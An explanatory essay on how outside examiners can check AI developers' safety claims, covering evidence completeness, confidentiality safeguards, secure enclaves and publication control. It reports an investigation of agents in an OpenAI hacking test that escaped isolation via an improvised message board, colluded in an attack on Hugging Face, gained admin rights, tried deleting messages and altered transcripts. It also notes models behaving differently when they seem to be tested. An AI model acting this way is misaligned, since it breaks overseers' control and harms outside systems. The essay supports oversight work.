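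The extra caution that Transluce found when users seemed to work at an AI lab is a mild form of this.

An examiner can make test requests harder to recognize by taking them from real conversations, where privacy rules allow it, and sending them through ordinary accounts. Comparing the audit results with the live service's logs also helps. If the assistant refuses 99.95% of dangerous requests in the audit but 99.05% of similar ones from real users, the gap needs an explanation. Attestation can rule out a substituted model or a relaxed filter, and the examiner then has to find out how the test requests differed from the real ones.

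## Whether the evidence is complete

The 3,000 answers from the refusal test could pass every check on custody and model identity and still come from only the cleanest of 14 runs. The evidence would have integrity, because nobody has altered it since it was captured, but it would be incomplete, because it leaves out the other 13 runs, which are relevant to the question.

An examiner can test an item's integrity by examining the item itself, but can't test completeness this way because any missing items aren't there to hash. Completeness also depends on the question the evidence is meant to answer. The 3,000 answers are a complete record of one run, but not of how often the assistant fails.

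### Six days at OpenAI

The best public test of this distinction is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined what AI agents did, and why, in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills when agents it had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which contracted Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research.

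The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They had agreed to answer seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed. OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly and had to request data from staff. They also could not query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

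OpenAI allowed the investigators to describe the scope and terms of their work, but could redact any other non-public information. A statement at the top of the published report says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. These redactions include some quantities and some context about how OpenAI trained and used the main model. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning directly more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the published report to 30 direct quotations, so the investigators paraphrased others.

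OpenAI's own technical report describes events that fell outside these terms. Agents had begun leaving notes for one another in May, and the activity that finally alerted OpenAI took place on 19 July, both outside the agreed period. Another event fell within the period but outside the agreed questions. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the hacking test and an earlier message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The investigators had no mandate to assess whether that decision was reasonable, because it concerned OpenAI's conduct rather than that of its agents.

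The investigators also saw very little from the first ten days of the period. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a new copy of the system that held the messages, which erased the earlier board, and they received only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI assured them they were missing no critical steps. But it wrote in its report that it had preserved the old system's storage, so the earlier messages may still exist.

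### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

On the first visit, at the end of July, the investigators began with part of the message board and about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and the full board, which arrived late on the last day. The board had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Together, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

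OpenAI had found these 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. This is a sensible way to learn how a break-in happened, but it can miss agents that planned, recruited or helped without using the expected words.

On 3 August, the investigators proposed a broader set of data. They offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gaps clearly, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would have taken much longer. On the second visit, the investigators measured the gap using 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to an author in their transcripts. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and matched six.

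OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. The true share was perhaps 30%, allowing for matches that the search had missed. Both sides now agreed that most of the relevant activity was missing, and OpenAI invited the investigators back to see a fuller set. Measuring the gap may have persuaded the company to do this after a general request had failed.

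The new set had 1,196 transcripts, selected by a much simpler rule. It contained every run of the hacking test between 7 and 13 July, by either of the two models involved, whose transcript included the message board's storage address. Anyone with access to the same records could repeat that search and get the same list. The new set brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

The third visit changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The investigators had thought the name of one of the board's main coordinators referred to a project phase, and only then realised that it belonged to an agent. They also discovered that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though every alteration they found was a small and obvious test.

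### Tracing 100 messages

Wijk and colleagues repeated their check to estimate how complete the larger set was. The message board records what agents posted, and each transcript separately records what one agent did, so every message should correspond to an action in some transcript. A message without a corresponding action suggests that a transcript is missing or has a gap. The researchers drew 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July, excluding files, and had an AI agent look for the action that produced each one.

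| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The more detailed breakdown in the report adds up to 101, perhaps because one message from an automated script fits two of its categories.

The best estimate is therefore that agents in the data set wrote 99% of the messages, though a sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. If the true share of messages from missing agents is *p*, the chance of finding at most one in 100 is (1 − *p*)^100 + 100*p*(1 − *p*)^99. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.7%, so at 95% confidence, agents in the data set wrote at least 95.3% of the messages. Wijk and colleagues put the share at "well over 95%", which is slightly stronger than this sample alone supports.

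The same calculation for the exact actions, with seven missing out of 100, gives at least 87%. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts stop early, and others lost material when the system reset an agent's computer to an earlier state. A separate calculation suggested that resets had erased 7.5% of the activity. The investigators lowered this estimate to 3% or 4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers cannot check the adjustment.

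How much the remaining gap matters depends on the claim. The board had about 63,000 messages that were not files, so 1% is about 630 messages and 4.7% is about 3,000. Even 3,000 missing messages would be unlikely to overturn the finding that hundreds of agents cooperated. The investigators also reported that no agent in their transcripts tried to alert a human and that only three to six considered it, but a single missing transcript could contain an exception.

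The check also cannot reveal agents that never posted on the board, because its sample came from there. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the same internal system. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not examine it carefully. They also knew of some exchanges on outside services. Because they told the AI agent to try other methods whenever it failed, it may have produced a few false matches.

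### Missing times, a late copy and an AI reader

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times quickly enough. The order of actions matters because a claim that one agent inspired another depends on which acted first. The investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times of the actions in between by spacing them evenly.

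They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. But known times tend to cluster, so the test is a poor measure of accuracy in the stretches without them. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

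OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the period ended. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the board, so they could perhaps have deleted or edited messages before OpenAI copied them. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and fail, and judged it unlikely that the board had changed materially, but they had no transcripts from the days after 13 July to confirm this. Any deletions would have made the evidence incomplete and left nothing to examine. A hash of the board, held by someone outside since 13 July, would have shown whether it had changed.

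Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than the three investigators could read in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. The same model was one of the two used in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents.

It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no case of it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

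A record is useful to the examiner only if someone reads it accurately. People could check the AI's analysis by reading a random sample of transcripts in full and counting what it missed. A model from a different developer could also repeat part of the analysis. OpenAI might refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could run a model with public weights on its own computers.

### Was the investigation independent?

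Some critics objected that three people with six days and a fixed list of questions could not investigate an event of this size. Others thought it unacceptable to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack. The harshest critics said OpenAI got credit for an outside investigation without facing the scrutiny of one. They denied that the work was independent at all, because OpenAI chose the period, could redact the report, and could decline to invite anybody after the next incident.

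The complaint about scope is hard to answer. The investigators agreed not to examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. These questions may matter most for preventing another incident. The public also lacks some basic records. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions told agents to use only one specific vulnerability, but without the exact wording, readers cannot check whether it encouraged cheating.

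The investigators wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. These considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and its comments led to corrections and to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators stand by their substantive conclusions.

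Readers cannot tell which judgement calls the pressure affected. It seems more likely to have softened the wording than changed the figures, because the report includes many details that reflect badly on OpenAI. One is that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. An examiner mainly concerned with pleasing the company would probably have left that out.

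### What METR asked for, and its agreement with Anthropic

On 28 July, the day before it reached terms with OpenAI, METR published its view of what such an investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It wants those researchers to establish what happened, then look for its causes in training and judge whether the planned repairs would address them.

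For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests experiments that remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was a narrower investigation.

METR's next agreement was broader. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. Its staff had found them with an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, they found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using an automated filter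 to select 9.2 million for an AI model to review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The count of three could be wrong even if every transcript in the first search was accurate. Preparing the evidence for an outsider exposed the error before the outsider had read any of it.

In the same assessment, published on 9 September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate all four incidents. The table compares the terms of that investigation with METR's proposal and with the work at OpenAI.

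| | METR's proposal | At OpenAI | Agreement with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Run every model involved | Only the one behind about 5% of the agents | Not specified in the announcement |
| Transcripts | Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300, nearly all from one week | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Training data | Search it with AI classifiers | No | Not specified in the announcement |
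| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days | Eight weeks, with extensions by mutual agreement |

Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary. Eight weeks from the announcement was 4 November. As of 23 November, METR's list of publications, *Updates*, included no report on these incidents. METR may simply have extended the work or still be writing it up, but until it reports, the broader terms remain only a promise.

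The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic can change quickly. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked in October from a single internal document. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only one document can judge whether its argument is coherent, but they cannot find out what it omits.

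That same month, Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to its internal systems comparable to an employee's, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). The reviewers had extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

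### Tests of completeness

The examiner, rather than the developer, should define the search. In the refusal example, asking for "the results of the final test" lets the developer decide which test was final. It is better to ask for every run since 1 October that sent any of the 3,000 requests to any version of the assistant, on any server. The developer should also state which storage it searched and how many runs it found. The examiner can then repeat the search or ask someone independent to repeat it.

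Searches also miss things, so the examiner should test them on items known to exist. Anthropic's larger scan found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because a scan with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 5% of the time. The examiner can get stronger evidence by planting known items. For example, the examiner could send 30 dangerous requests from ordinary customer accounts, then ask the developer to pull all such requests from its live logs. If the search returns all 30, it probably finds at least 90% of requests like these.

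Random sampling can reveal missing records only if the sample comes from outside the records being checked. Financial auditors check that recorded sales happened by picking entries from the ledger and looking for the delivery notes, but to find sales missing from the ledger, they start with the delivery notes. Wijk and colleagues did the second kind of test when they started from the message board and looked for the transcripts. The auditor of the refusal assistant should likewise start outside the binder, for example with the log of the server that receives all requests. If the developer ran the test 14 times and supplied one run, only about 7 of 100 random test requests from that log would appear in the binder.

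Small omissions are harder to catch by sampling. The developer in the earlier example removed 25 failures from a test of 10,000 requests, and a random sample of 100 would have only about a 22% chance of including any of them. The auditor would need to sample about 1,130 requests to raise that chance to 95%. Comparing totals takes much less work. If the server counted 10,000 requests and the results file has 9,975, the auditor knows that 25 are missing, though not which ones or why.

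Independent records are most useful when the developer does not control them. Wijk and colleagues found that the end of the attack in their transcripts matched the date Hugging Face reported cutting off access. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions. Tracing a random sample of those actions back to the transcripts could reveal agents that took part in the attack without posting on the board. For the refusal test, an outside contractor's invoice could provide a similar independent check.

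The developer should sign a list of what it has withheld. For each item or group of items, the list should give a description, the quantity, the reason for withholding it, and the name of the person who decided. The signer should also state whether any of the withheld material could change the answers to the examiner's questions. Descriptions should be specific enough for the examiner to challenge, such as "212 messages between the safety team and its lawyers, 3 to 9 November" rather than "some internal communications". A false list also creates a clearer case for penalties than a silent omission, because a named person has vouched for it.

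A signed list covers only what the signer knows about. On 30 July, someone at Anthropic could have signed a list of its incidents in good faith and still left one out. So the list should also name the places nobody has looked.

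## Protecting confidential information during an examination

An examiner who asks for every run on every server will receive a lot of material the developer has good reason to keep private. The server that ran the refusal test may also hold results for an unreleased model. In their messages about the 25 "ambiguous" failures, staff may also discuss how the company trains its models. Some limits on who reads this material, and where, barely hinder the examiner, but others make the examination pointless.

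### Six kinds of secret

A trade secret is business knowledge that is valuable because competitors lack it, such as the mix of data used to train a model. People who have seen it can repeat it from memory, so a ban on copying protects it only partly. The model's weights are usually a trade secret too, but nobody can steal them without the file because they consist of billions of numbers, too many to memorise.

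Security details, such as the threshold at which an output filter blocks an answer, would help an attacker get past a safeguard, but they lose most of their value once the developer replaces it. Personal data mostly concerns users, who take no part in the negotiations between developer and auditor. Hazardous knowledge, such as a working method for making a nerve agent, could harm people who have never used the product.

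The examiner has secrets as well, mainly the test requests, which the developer should not see in advance.

### The argument from leakage

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, report that developers mainly worry about leaks of intellectual property, reverse engineering and tampering with their models. The argument against deep access has three premises:

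1. Access for an examiner raises the chance of a leak.
2. A leak would do serious harm.
3. No safer arrangement would give the examiner the same findings.

Even if all three are true, the developer still has to show that the expected harm outweighs the value of the findings. Refusing access also does harm. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, reports that respondents to the agency's consultation saw lack of access as one of the main barriers to holding AI developers accountable.

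### Does access make a leak more likely?

Confidential material that developers share with outsiders sometimes leaks. Hurel and colleagues note that in 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

METR (2026) disclosed two incidents of its own on 31 August. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The server was supposed to require a login, but a flaw in its AI-written app turned off the login check without warning for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, a code that lets a program use a developer's models through a particular account. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of free credits that the developer had given METR.

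METR did not notice sooner because its own tests often cause heavy use and strange error messages. The key had no spending limit, and METR was not paying for the credits.

The key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive. METR found no sign that the attacker got anything else. It revoked the researcher's access, replaced the exposed credentials and told the developer. It then tightened its rules on putting METR credentials on outside equipment, introduced security reviews for apps that researchers put online, added spending alerts where possible and hired a security lead.

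The second incident came closer to exposing secrets. METR's public website for viewing transcripts accepted read-only database queries, and a bug let outsiders reach unpublished data. The database was meant to cover only public models but accidentally included some sensitive data, a category that includes private models' outputs and the hidden reasoning of models. An independent security researcher reported the bug. Attackers had tried the service in passing in May, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the bug or read any private data. METR now runs its public services separately from its internal systems.

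The March theft is weaker evidence for the first premise than the $600,000 suggests, because METR had kept that researcher away from its partners' secrets. The second incident is better evidence because a mistake made secrets accessible to an outsider. It also shows that read-only access prevents changes to records but doesn't keep them confidential.

Evaluators are attractive targets because they hold secrets from several developers. METR's first Frontier Risk Report involved access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Companies that supply testing tools have the same problem. Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing*, describes how an intruder took 29 API keys in October through an inactive account at Comet, which runs a platform for testing AI applications.

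A developer's own staff can also leak secrets. Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing AI trade secrets. If 500 employees can already read a document, three auditors increase the number of readers by only 0.6%. But the auditors may also bring another organisation's laptops, cloud accounts and passwords, so the risk may rise by much more. Auditor access therefore does increase the risk of a leak, but the size of the increase depends heavily on what the auditors can take away.

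### How much harm would a leak do?

The second premise is strongest for weights. A developer can't recall a stolen copy, and the thief can train it further to remove its safeguards. But the harm depends on the model. Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor a few months after the leak, so it evidently did not regard such a loss as a disaster. The loss would be worse if the model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack.

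Most of what an auditor needs for the refusal claim is much less sensitive. If the assistant refused nearly all of the 3,000 requests, anyone who stole the answers would get thousands of refusals and perhaps one dangerous passage. A competitor would learn almost nothing from the list of test runs. Sensitivity can also be temporary, since a release date that is valuable in October may be public by November.

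Embarrassment is not a reason for a developer to withhold a poor test result from an examiner, whose job includes finding such results.

Developers have an incentive to apply the word "confidential" broadly. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that companies can invoke trade secrecy with little evidence, and that merely asserting it is often enough to obstruct access. An examiner can reasonably ask for a reason for each group of items, including who could exploit the information, how, and for how long. The answer should be specific enough to assess, such as "A competitor could copy our data mixture for the next two years."

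### The access and risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with funding from Google. They consulted 39 experts, some of them from AI developers, and considered outside evaluators, but not regulators, of closed models. Their matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of threat. A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, a medium rating means it meaningfully helps, and a low rating means its contribution is indirect or limited.

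The half of the matrix not shown in the table covers tampering with the model, harmful use of its abilities, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the examination ends.

| Access to | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its capabilities | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Internals, to read | High | Medium | Medium | High |
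| Internals, to change | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Settings, such as the system prompt | Not rated | Not rated | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |
| Tools and connections | Not rated | Not rated | Medium | Not rated |
| Computing hardware | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |

The matrix separates risks that people often lump together. It assigns no risk of model theft to an auditor who needs only test results, so a developer cannot sensibly refuse that auditor on those grounds. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, mainly because an intruder could alter how the model behaves for everyone. That risk is much smaller if the auditor changes a disposable copy that no customer uses.

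Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and they do not show how likely a leak is. The ratings also include risk that exists without an examiner. For example, access to the model's answers is rated medium for theft because someone could train a copy of the model on them, but any paying customer can try that. An examiner adds much more risk when the developer switches the filters off. The matrix leaves out what the examiner would learn, so it is not enough to decide whether access is worthwhile.

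The paper suggests technical, procedural and contractual controls for every threat in the matrix except tampering with the model. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls, which include automatic expiry of credentials and systems that prevent any export of data. Some of the suggested procedures protect only one side. For example, logging sessions and reviewing query patterns may detect theft, but they also show the developer the examiner's tests.

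### Safer arrangements

Auditors can examine most documents without taking copies. They can read internal test results in a secured room at the developer's office, and search the files and recalculate the figures there. If they can keep adequate notes, their findings will be the same as if they had worked at their own desks. The room keeps the files off the auditors' computers. Auditors can still remember what they read, and the room reduces that risk only by limiting who enters.

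Developers generally prefer to share less at first. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices among the Forum's member AI developers, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. It also recommends that assessors show they can handle privileged access securely before they receive it. METR's two incidents support this last recommendation.

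The Forum speaks for developers, and its report does not specify who decides what is necessary. It says a representative model and existing documentation may be enough for an evaluator's own tests, and describes a version with limited safety training as only potentially helpful. Charnock and colleagues include a version without safety training in their lowest level of access. The Forum also warns that repeating a developer's test exactly may be infeasible if this would reveal sensitive techniques. That concern is fair, but the examiner should then report that the result has not been repeated.

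Staged access can resolve many disputes about necessity. The refusal auditor could start with the 3,000 answers and scores, then ask for the grading program if the scores looked odd, and for permission to fine-tune a copy if the model seemed to have hidden behaviors. At each stage the auditor would write down the question that remained open. Similarly, the EU's rule gives an authority access to source code only after it finds the data and documentation insufficient. Each stage needs a deadline, or the developer can use the procedure to delay the examination.

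Staged access works badly for finding omissions, because an auditor who receives a tidy set of results has no reason to ask for the next stage. Auditors should therefore have the right to search for missing runs from the start, in a secured room if necessary.

Examiners can often study personal data without reading individual records. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how outside researchers analysed data about the videos Dailymotion showed its users without seeing the data. This also spared both sides an extensive legal review. In a similar project, OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, outsiders examined a language model's private training data.

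Totals, especially small ones, can still reveal something about one person. The pilot in Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) therefore hid any count below 5 and added random noise to the rest, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a privacy setting, ε, of 1. Adding or removing one person then changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 2.7. For a simple count, the chance that the noise exceeds *t* in either direction is e^(−ε*t*), so it exceeds 3 about 5% of the time.

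The pilot's rule is accurate enough for a count of 10,000 users but useless for rare failures. Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 dangerous requests from real users' logs. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1% if the auditor finds no failures and about 0.3% if the auditor finds four. The claim might hold in the first case but lacks support in the second, and the rule would hide both counts. Removing names and letting the auditor read the conversations in a secured room would protect users without hiding the counts.

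### Hiding the model and the tests

Examiners can make the same argument about leakage, because test questions sent to a developer's servers may leak into training and ruin the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most proposals for secure examinations protect the model's owner but neglect the evaluator. Some require the owner to read and approve the evaluator's code.

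A secure enclave can protect both parties' secrets, because each party can check what software is running there before it sends anything. OpenMined, a non-profit, has built software called PySyft for this purpose. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

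Each organisation provided its asset and a fake version with the same format. A researcher wrote the test program using the fakes, and both organisations read and approved it. The enclave then received the real model and questions, ran the program, sent the result to the researcher and shut down. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the assets, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

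The trial involved no real secrets. It used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology data set in place of the institute's tests. The trial left several practical problems unsolved. The researcher could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. A large model would need many linked enclaves, and the timing of messages between them might reveal something about the model's design. Participants also found the technical details of the security checks hard to follow.

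Two later pilots used real confidential material. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, in an enclave on Google's cloud. One test used unreleased questions on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from MLCommons, a consortium that makes AI benchmarks. AVERI, a non-profit research institute, decrypted and judged the answers. The other test used private prompts from Singapore's AI Safety Institute about harmful content in a local context. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and the design was meant to prevent Google from seeing the prompts or answers.

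In principle, each side can also hide parts of its code. The enclave checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out, such as adding two arrays of numbers. But the Gemini model relied on Google's own software, and replacing it would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore knowingly accepted that some code went uninspected.

Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that Google's services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. So the evaluators' protection from Google depended partly on trusting Google. An independent host and verifier would reduce that reliance. The paper gives no scores, so it is evidence that the method can run but not that the model is safe.

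Hiding the tests also disadvantages the developer, who cannot read the request and object when an evaluator counts an answer as a failure. After the refusal test, the examiner could show the developer 100 of the 3,000 requests, chosen at random, with their answers and scores. The examiner would have to retire those 100 requests, but the developer could check whether the scoring was fair.

Google's own researchers now contradict the third premise, at least for tests that fit in one enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the method removes the need to choose between exposing the prompts and exposing the weights. Nobody has yet demonstrated the method on the largest models. An examiner can still analyse such a model on the developer's servers without copying the weights, but the developer may then see the tests.

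### Duties of secrecy

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the act, including the Commission, national authorities and notified bodies, to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. The duty protects trade secrets and source code, but also the effectiveness of inspections and audits, so an official who leaked inspection plans could breach it. *Article 63 Confidentiality* of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act places a very similar duty on "all parties involved".

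Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk and exercising their powers. They must protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. When police, immigration or asylum authorities develop certain high-risk systems themselves, the technical documentation stays on their premises. Examiners can demand immediate access or a copy, but only those with the right security clearance may see it.

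Oxford Law Blogs objects that the act does not define "strictly necessary", which gives companies room to resist requests. A company can dispute whether a particular item is necessary, but Article 78 does not let it refuse a request merely because the answer contains a trade secret. The article requires the authority to keep the secret confidential. Article 78 also covers documents that national authorities obtain under Article 74.

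The deletion rule could conflict with the need to preserve evidence. If an authority deletes the 3,000 answers after its investigation and the developer later contests the finding, nobody outside the company may be able to show what the answers were. The authority should count as still needing the answers while an appeal is possible. Once it no longer is, the authority could delete the answers and keep only their hashes.

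Private auditors' confidentiality duties come from contracts and professional rules. Accountants, for example, generally may not disclose a client's information without permission or a legal reason. These duties deter auditors from deliberate disclosure, but they do not bind outsiders such as the thief who took METR's key.

Examiners therefore also need good habits. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), published a month before the theft, describes six levels of confidentiality and animal codenames for unreleased models. Only the people evaluating a model can see its answers, and new staff practise responding to awkward questions. METR warns them that a calendar event's title can reveal a secret, and that saying METR doesn't have access to one model can help a listener guess which other model it has.

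For each kind of secret, the table gives the safeguard that limits the examiner least while making a serious leak unlikely. The last column shows when an examination needs a stricter one.

| Secret | Least restrictive adequate safeguard | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Full reading and search in a secured room, with notes and a duty of secrecy | If the examiner also works for a competitor, appoint someone else |
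| Model weights | Analysis on the developer's servers, with no permission to copy the weights | If the examiner's tests are also secret, use an enclave |
| Security details | Full details for a few named people, on computers that block export | If a leaked flaw would be easy to exploit, keep the details on site until the developer repairs it |
| Personal data | Totals where they answer the question; otherwise, conversations without names in a secured room | If small totals could identify someone and rare events do not matter, add noise |
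| Hazardous knowledge | Full answers for vetted specialists, and extracts with matching hashes for everyone else | If even an extract would help an attacker, share only the specialists' scores |
| The examiner's tests | No logging and a contractual ban on training, for requests the examiner will use once | If the examiner will reuse the tests or they are classified, use an enclave |

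## Who decides what is published

Suppose the auditor of the refusal assistant sends the developer a draft report that says the output filter was off during part of the test, gives the threshold at which the filter blocks an answer, and concludes that the evidence does not support the 99.9% claim. The developer objects to all three statements. It may be right about the filter's status during the test, and it may have good reason to want the threshold removed, but it should not get to decide the report's conclusion.

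### Correcting, redacting and blocking

A developer that reviews a draft may have three powers, which contracts often don't distinguish. The first is to point out factual errors, for example by producing a log that shows the filter was on. The second is to redact confidential details, such as the filter's threshold. The third is to change or block conclusions, for example by replacing "does not support" with "largely supports" or by stopping the report from being published. If the developer has this third power, readers cannot tell whether a conclusion is the auditor's or the developer's.

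OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before they published anything. The company said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts set no limit on its reasons for refusing approval, so it could also block a conclusion it disliked. Several testers published after such a review, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers.

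The excerpts also define confidential information broadly. One definition includes the terms of the agreement, so a tester might have needed permission to tell readers about the approval clause. Another includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. If OpenAI shelved a model because of a tester's findings, the public might never read those findings.

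A developer can sometimes use redaction to achieve the same effect as blocking publication. If it removes the sentence "The developer ran this test 14 times" as an internal detail, the report's remaining claim that the assistant had no failures in 3,000 requests becomes misleading. Delay can have a similar effect. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is reasonable when the problem is a way around a filter, which attackers could use the same day, but without a deadline the report may come out after the model has left the market.

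### Four tests of independence

An examiner is independent to the extent that the developer cannot influence the findings. It helps to ask who pays, who sets the scope, who controls publication and who can end the examiner's access.

Payment gets the most attention. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, which works inside the company. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic is paying Faculty and conceded in the same announcement that this is not how it should work. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. That rule removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but a firm that hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the company.

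A developer that sets the scope of an audit can limit it to unimportant questions, even if the auditor answers them honestly. For example, an auditor who may test only blunt requests in English will have no findings to report about disguised requests.

A developer can end access without giving a reason, which makes this power easy to overlook. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing. On the same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to another organisation, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. Nothing indicates that Anthropic meant to punish the institute, but an examiner who depends on invitations has to consider the possibility.

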